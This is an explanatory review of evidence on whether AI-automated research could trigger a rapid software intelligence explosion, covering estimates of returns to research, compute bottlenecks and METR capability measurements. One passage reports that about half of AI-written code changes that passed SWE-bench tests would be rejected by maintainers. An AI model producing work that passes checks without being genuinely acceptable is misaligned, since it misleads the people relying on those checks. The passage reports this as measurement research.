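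As software approaches such a limit, r must fall, eventually to zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above human level. Being the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science doesn't make humans the cleverest animals possible. If the limit is a thousand times beyond the first expert-level systems, the formula could be a good guide throughout the period when those systems overtake human organisations.

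Ord's main contribution is to show how the time between generations of AI systems limits the speed of progress. AI improves in steps, whereas Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous. In each step, a system does some research, the company uses the results to build a better system, and the better system takes over the research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into that time. If every cycle takes at least a week, progress can't reach infinity in a finite time, no matter how large the improvement in each cycle.

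Ray Solomonoff's early model of an intelligence explosion meets this condition. Computers double in speed after two years, and the digital researchers running on them then need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If the cycles shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of their original length and so on, speed would never become infinite, because the total time would grow without limit.

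Growth could still accelerate with a minimum generation time. Ord gives the example of a growth rate that rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. If that pattern continued, capability would grow faster than exponentially but stay finite at every date, although someone using the standard equation would take the rising rate as a sign of an approaching singularity. Ord expects this kind of growth by default.

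The time it takes to train models could limit this acceleration. In the example with r = 1.5, software efficiency doubles every 18 days once progress is ten times as fast. According to Chan and colleagues, long training runs currently take three months or more. A company that needed three months for each generation would have to make each one 32 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. It could instead shorten its training runs, or rely on improvements that don't need a new run, such as better tools and further training of an existing model.

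Ord sketches a likely course for an intelligence explosion. Growth starts at the exponential rate of human research, then speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and the cycles shorten. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth settles at a much higher but constant exponential rate, then levels off near some ceiling. This is slower than the formula predicts for r = 1.5, but it could still displace human researchers quickly. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-speed progress every year.

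### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can observe r under full automation yet, so researchers estimate it from years when people did the research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In one of its rougher estimates, Forethought compares the typical computer algorithm for large problems, which has improved by about 28% a year over recent decades, with the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which has grown by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

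The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Chan and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

r can exceed 1 even in fields where ideas have become harder to find. Computer hardware is one such field, and Davidson estimated its r at about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Research spending on chips rose a great deal, but computing power per dollar rose far more. Davidson's estimates may be too high, and they measure research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as researchers. The feedback argument requires an r that counts only labour, which would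 be lower.

Forethought collected Epoch AI's estimates for several fields of AI and related software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced new estimates for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given | Forethought |
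| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Not given | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Not given | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and only the one for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1. Language models are also the most relevant field, since the first expert-level AI researchers will probably be built on them.

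Forethought's best guess of r for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4. This is higher than the measured values because training efficiency leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which might double r. It also leaves out abilities that no earlier system had with any amount of compute, which might double r again. Both adjustments are judgments rather than measurements. Forethought then lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. This lower range is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, and it includes both values at which progress would fade rapidly and values at which it would accelerate rapidly.

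Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how long it would take for the pace of progress to increase tenfold. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate rises with A^0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. At that rate, the pace increases tenfold after eight and a half doublings. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months and rounding up to nine doublings, they estimate a total of about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

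If λ is 1 rather than an implausible 1.40, and r is unchanged, their method gives about 23 months. Their calculation also starts at today's pace of progress, so it leaves out the initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers. This error is probably larger and in the opposite direction. They further assume that r stays constant and that nothing else holds research back.

### What the historical data leave out

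Ho and Whitfill's count of published authors is an imperfect measure of research effort, because AI companies publish only part of their work and ideas cross between fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a technique called residual connections that came from research on image recognition. Counting only authors who write about language therefore misses part of the effort behind language models, while counting everyone in AI includes many people whose work had no effect on them.

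The estimate of r is too low if research effort in the uncounted neighbouring fields grew more slowly than in the counted one, because total effort then grew more slowly than measured effort. It is too high if effort in those fields grew faster.

Software progress is also hard to measure. Most estimates use the compute needed to train a model to a given level, but the number of AI researchers a company can have depends on the compute needed to run each one. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both. Progress in a field can also seem steady on one reasonable scale and accelerating on another. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

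A more serious problem is that compute grew over the same years. If extra chips produced some of the progress credited to researchers, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. How much lower depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got diverging answers to that question from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

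### Progress that came from scale

More chips may also have raised measured progress without any new ideas. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance.

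Most of the improvements less than doubled training efficiency on their own. Together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, they made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for inventions they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

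Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by comparing models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. By extrapolation, it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023. Balancing model size against training data also becomes more valuable as models grow. At 2023 compute levels, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and this balancing together contributed 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

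Companies therefore seem to have gained efficiency year after year partly by using an old invention on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that all use the same algorithm but train on more compute each year. The algorithm's efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

This lowers the likely value of r in two ways. First, a 3,360-fold gain is a factor of about 2.1 a year, while a 22,000-fold gain over the same period is about 2.5 a year. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, r falls by about a fifth, which would reduce the estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 1.5. Second, the part of the gain that came from moving old inventions to larger computers would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute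 could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

This 88% of past progress is still relevant to automated research, though, because even a company with a fixed stock of chips would have an enormous number of them. If its AI researchers invented a successor to the Transformer that worked especially well at large scale, the company would get the full benefit at once. But such an invention appeared only once in the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, which is too little evidence to estimate how often a much larger research staff could produce one. AI researchers could also overlook such inventions, because they may look unimpressive in small tests.

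The results are extrapolated from experiments on much smaller models. The largest had 29 million parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns, while leading models of 2023 had many billions. A small error in the estimated rate at which the LSTM improves with scale would change the 2023 figure considerably, and the LSTM might have done better with better tuning. The study also leaves out the reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning that have driven much of the progress since 2023.

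### More researchers or more capable ones

Models based on a single r assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace, while if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

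Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software rather than compute. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do. These figures imply returns to research effort of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that research tasks are hard for AI because they are long, which may not be true of work that depends on research taste.

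Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that it doubles about every nine months, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the two growth rates gives returns (r) of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With r at 1.07, the pace in the worked example would take about ten years to rise tenfold. On this estimate, a fast transition would have to come mainly from the initial jump in research labour, because the feedback afterwards would add little.

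Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent acceleration even when both conditions hold. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. The acceleration is therefore more likely to be limited by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support than by the range of tasks they can do.

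Two other economists, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say in a July note for METR (2026) that the greatest uncertainty is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as AI systems become more capable. They list several reasons an acceleration might fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli considers the rate of efficiency improvement in the leading AI systems the most useful thing to measure. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. AI companies could probably measure the rate much better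 than outsiders, who must infer it from the prices of openly available models and from published training methods.

Even an exact value of r would leave part of the question open. In Trammell's model, which limits how many researchers a company can use at once, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Ord adds that returns can change as AI improves, so measuring them over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a later explosion. He suggests also tracking whether r is rising or falling and how much companies can shorten the time between generations of AI systems.

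## Could computing power, data or slow experiments hold the acceleration back?

The calculations with r assume that research depends only on researchers. AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a software intelligence explosion by definition adds no chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, most of them might be waiting to run an experiment.

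AI systems that do research run on chips, so they use computing power that could otherwise go to the experiments they design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cancelling final training runs would free up little compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that these runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so giving all of that to experiments would have raised the compute available for them by about a ninth.

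### How well can labour replace compute?

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily research labour can stand in for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human and AI together) and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

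Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, so research effort is also 1. A company then gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips. With σ = 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, and research effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. Multiplying labour by another ten thousand would add almost nothing.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
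|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers the company adds. That ceiling can be very high. At σ = 0.9, the company could multiply its research effort several hundred times before the shortage of chips stopped it, which would probably be enough to leave human researchers far behind. The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight of compute. If γ is only 0.1, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 10 times the starting research effort instead of twice.

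The elasticity also changes the value of r needed for lasting acceleration. If σ is above 1, labour can grow without compute holding it back, and the threshold for r is still 1. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) must exceed 1. With equal weights, r must exceed 2, slightly more than Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.9 for language models. If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if better software makes further ideas easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

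### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, researchers' wages rose while the price of compute fell. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying much more compute per employee. For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and compute per employee rises fourfold, σ is 2.

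The data are thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts come from a business database and include staff who do no research. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

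Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that abundant AI labour could largely make up for a fixed stock of chips. They then tried a second version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. In this version, they measured compute as the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its frontier training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

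The two versions give opposite answers because they use different prices for the same purchases. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies bought so much compute that wages took a smaller share of their spending, which suggests that compute can replace labor. The other uses the cost of an experiment near the size of a frontier model, which rose faster than wages because those models grew so quickly. Companies kept paying for these experiments even as they took a larger share of the budget, which suggests that the experiments have no substitute.

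Neither version is convincing. The baseline uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate. The second version assumes a ratio of a third, which keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant for a decade. They warn that its result could be badly wrong because it depends so heavily on that assumption. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

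The baseline estimate also depends on the data and method used. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. It is close to the 0.9 in the table, where compute does eventually limit research, but only after a very large increase.

### Smaller, better-chosen and cheaper experiments

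People who doubt the compute objection reply that AI researchers could get more out of each chip, for instance by testing ideas on small models. If a test that uses a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version and find that it makes no difference to the condition for an explosion, because human researchers already do it. For small tests to make a difference, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from them.

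Small tests can also mislead. They would understate the Transformer's advantage, for example, because it grows with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. The paper also suggests that the past may exaggerate this limit, because companies expected to have more compute each year and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

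Another reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. AI researchers with plenty of time could study old results and debate a design before using any computing power to test it. But if one experiment in ten now produces something useful, perfect choices would raise the yield at most tenfold. Choosing well also depends on research taste, which forecasters expect AI systems to acquire later than coding skill.

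AI engineers could make the code for experiments more efficient, but some of the possible gains are small. Code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can only double in speed. Better training algorithms have no such obvious limit, but Whitfill and Wu argue that these algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments. The same algorithms also improve the frontier model, so an experiment that keeps up with it needs as many chips as before.

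Most of these gains would come once, soon after AI systems took over the research. They could make the initial jump in progress larger than the number of chips alone would imply. For the acceleration to last, the AI researchers would need a gain they could repeat. The most promising candidate is learning to predict full-size results from ever smaller tests.

### Training runs that take months

Even a company with plenty of compute for experiments has to train each new model, which can take months. But it can divide its efficiency gains between better models and shorter training runs. If its software has become 100 times as efficient, it can spend three months training a model with 100 times the effective compute. Or it can train a model with ten times the effective compute in nine days, then use that model to work on the next improvement for the rest of the three months.

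Shorter runs produce smaller models and also reduce the advantage of inventions that work best at large scale, because on a fixed stock of chips, a nine-day run uses a tenth of the computing operations of a 90-day run. A company would therefore probably mix short runs with occasional long ones.

Research can also speed up while a long run is under way, because engineers can reduce the computing power the existing model needs and so run more AI researchers on the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as a separate feedback loop and shows that it could make progress accelerate even if better training alone would not. The evidence so far suggests that this loop is weak. In an experiment that METR published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell also proposes to use as a test. The agents found improvements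 at little cost at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People who contribute to the same project estimate that human labour costs about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly than the agents' did.

### Scarce data where feedback is slow

AI systems learn fastest when a computer can check their answers. A company can generate millions of programming problems with automatic tests, but it can only learn the outcome of a long research project by carrying it out. If a project takes six months to show whether it was a good idea, the company gets two rounds of feedback a year, even if it runs thousands of projects at once.

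For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve slowly for lack of data. AI companies would then need few human researchers for work with quick, measurable results, while other organisations would notice much less change.

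The same problem could arise within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI systems learn to improve only one of them. If they make that one 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls from 1 to 0.505, so training as a whole becomes 1.98 times as efficient. The arithmetic is the same as for σ = 0.5 in the table. The paper calls such an episode a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

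Researchers disagree about how scarce data will be. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, including cleaner text for initial training and purpose-built problems for later training. Cleaning text seems to give a one-time gain, but AI systems could help write new problems and tests. Ho and colleagues argued that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the data they have, which would make a data shortage less likely. AI systems that are good only at measurable work might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples. That would remove much of the problem, though nobody knows how hard that discovery would be.

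### Tasks that resist automation

Some research tasks may remain beyond AI systems for a long time. Amdahl's law then limits how much the rest can help, but Tadepalli gets a higher limit by allowing people to move to the tasks that AI can't do, and by allowing extra work on automated tasks to compensate partly for too little work on the others. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output can rise at most to

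(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, σ is 0 and the limit is the same as Amdahl's.

Tadepalli's calibration uses 0.61, which limits output to about 6 times its former level with half of the tasks automated and about 370 times with 90% automated. A company with AI labour equal to 100 times its human staff would reach about 5.5 times its former output in the first case, but only about 68 times in the second. The tenth of the work that is not automated would therefore constrain output much less than under Amdahl's law, where the limit would be tenfold. However, economists have little direct evidence for using 0.61 for tasks inside an AI company.

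In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the question to the whole economy with a model that connects software research, hardware research and the production of goods. In the model, better chips allow more AI workers to run, which speeds up research on both chips and software, and the extra output funds further research and production. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

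*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the work, estimates that automating only 13% of tasks evenly across all sectors would reach the threshold for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware. A shortage of chips could therefore ease as AI systems learn to design better ones, though factories would still have to make them.

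The low threshold comes from assuming that AI and human tasks combine with an elasticity of exactly 1. Under that assumption, doing 100 times as much of 13% of the tasks raises output 1.8-fold, and doing a million times as much raises it sixfold, with no upper limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, output could never rise by more than 15%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue for this kind of limit, which they call weak links. As AI workers become abundant, each additional one matters less, and growth increasingly depends on the tasks that only people can do.

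Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that explosive growth can still occur if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because the human share of the work then shrinks before it can hold back the rest. The disagreement then becomes about how quickly AI takes over new tasks rather than how many it can do at a given moment.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee rapid acceleration. Just above it, growth could take many decades to become dramatic. In one simple simulation without bottlenecks, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. AI systems would presumably overtake human researchers well before growth became infinite, so six years is not an estimate of how long overtaking them would take.

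Forethought roughly estimated in 2025 that the software feedback loop had a 50% chance of being able to sustain acceleration alone, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. On these estimates, the two hardware loops are the most likely to sustain acceleration, but they are also the slowest.

### How close were the systems of 2026?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a test for self-sustaining acceleration that uses data companies could collect. Acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1: the returns to research effort, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. Shortages of experiment compute, human labour or chips for running AI workers would reduce the second number, so the product could rise above 1 for a while and then fall below it.

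The paper takes the first number to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on that index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

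The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points gives an estimate for recent systems of about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, roughly half of what the loop needs.

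The 9% is probably too high as an average. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. Research output also rises by less than labour productivity, because part of the work depends on compute. However, an average over more than a year would hide any recent increase, and the paper forecasts that each additional point will have a larger effect as models improve.

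The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year that includes all sources of software progress. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. With Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.5-fold a year, it rises to about 18%. Two of the economists who wrote the paper describe the calibration as very loose in their METR note. The calibration gives companies a useful list of things to measure, but it can't establish whether the systems of 2026 were below the threshold.

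### If the stock of chips keeps growing

Assuming a fixed stock of chips helps isolate the effect of software, but companies are buying chips very quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the world's total AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

If the world's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, a company that kept its share would have 1.8 times as many chips after six months and 36 times as many after three years. In the example with 100 times the labour and σ = 0.5, research effort was limited to 1.98 times its starting level. Six months of chip growth would raise that to 3.6 times, and three years would raise it to 53 times. If σ were 1, three years of chip growth would raise research effort from 10 to 60 times its starting level. A severe shortage of compute could therefore prevent a transition within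 months but still allow one within a few years.

More chips would help less if experiments have to grow along with frontier models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. A company that used its new chips to make its training runs 36 times as large could run no more near-frontier experiments than before. To run more, it would have to increase the computing power for experiments faster than the size of its training runs, and accept a less capable model in the meantime. Continued growth in computing power also needs money and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for it, unless AI raises output enough to cover the cost.

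## How close are current AI systems to the abilities of an expert researcher?

As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems can finish well-specified programming tasks that take a skilled person about a week. They are much less reliable at the everyday work of an AI company, and they do worse than people on the few existing tests of judgment. No published evidence shows that any system could take over a top researcher's whole job.

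*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) splits AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data), running them and analysing the results. A senior researcher also has to keep a project coherent for months while its aims change. Most benchmarks cover software engineering, and few cover generating or ranking ideas, so the evidence is strongest for software engineering, which AI was likely to learn first.

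### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR's time horizon rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a fitted curve turns the results into a single number. If a task takes a person t hours, the agent's chance of success is roughly

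1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and b is 1. It would complete half of all week-long tasks and 83% of day-long ones, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person 24 minutes or less. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still fail often at ordinary work.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

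*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a month of work after about seven months and a year of work after about 20.

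The latest figures are also the least certain. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if its tests include tasks that the model fails, and the longest tasks in the set used for Claude Opus 4.6 took people about 30 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little basis for an upper limit, and its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026 METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The difficulty of the long tasks was also partly guesswork, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 test set.

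Longer tests are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost over a million dollars. This estimate is based on much higher pay than METR's minimum, but longer tests would be difficult even at lower rates, because every doubling of the horizon doubles the human time that a new test requires.

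### Writing and debugging code

AI systems come closest to expert level in coding. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild 25 real programs without seeing their source code. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months. When Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June, before the release of GPT-6, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% solved. On one of the largest tasks, an AI worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

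A reader objected that MirrorCode suits AI unusually well because the model can query the original program for the right answer at any time, and most of the programs break down into small standard functions. This is a reasonable objection to treating MirrorCode as a test of research, since a researcher who writes code for a new idea has no finished version to compare it with. Still, a system that keeps a coding project going for 19 days has some of the ability to sustain work that long research projects require.

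Code that passes its tests may still be unusable. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives models real problems from open-source projects and counts a problem as solved if the model's change passes the project's tests. For its March 2026 study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR had maintainers of such projects judge the changes. They rejected about half of those that had passed, for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to the news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, a model that passes the tests on 80% of problems would produce acceptable work on about 40%. Maintainers also reject changes that people write, so the gap between AI and human programmers is smaller than these figures imply. Poor style also matters less in code for an experiment that a company will run once than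 in software it will maintain for years.

Coding agents do some kinds of engineering much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often they complete its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. The feedback loop in which AI makes models cheaper to run therefore depends on one of the tasks that agents do worst.

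### Running experiments

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do a complete piece of AI development: post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small raw model, a target test such as competition mathematics or medical dialogue, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. It had to find its own data, choose a method, write the code and submit a trained model. The benchmark combines four raw models with seven tests.

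One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, first tried to train a model on 203,000 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained successfully, and traced a later crash to a missing configuration file, which it downloaded. After nine hours and 20 minutes, it had raised the model's score on a programming test from 0 to 37.3%, for $4.62 in model fees. The agent recovered from its mistakes much as a junior engineer might, although a more experienced one would probably have estimated the running time first. A timeout and an error message alerted the agent to these problems. Bugs that let an experiment finish but make its result wrong are harder to find, and this run provides no evidence on whether the agent could find them.

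In March 2026, the models trained by the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained. The raw models averaged 7.5%, but showing them a few worked examples in the prompt raised that to 18.1%, only about 5 percentage points below the best agent's result.

Later agents did far better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer scores for one of the four raw models, Qwen3-4B:

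| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Medical dialogue | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
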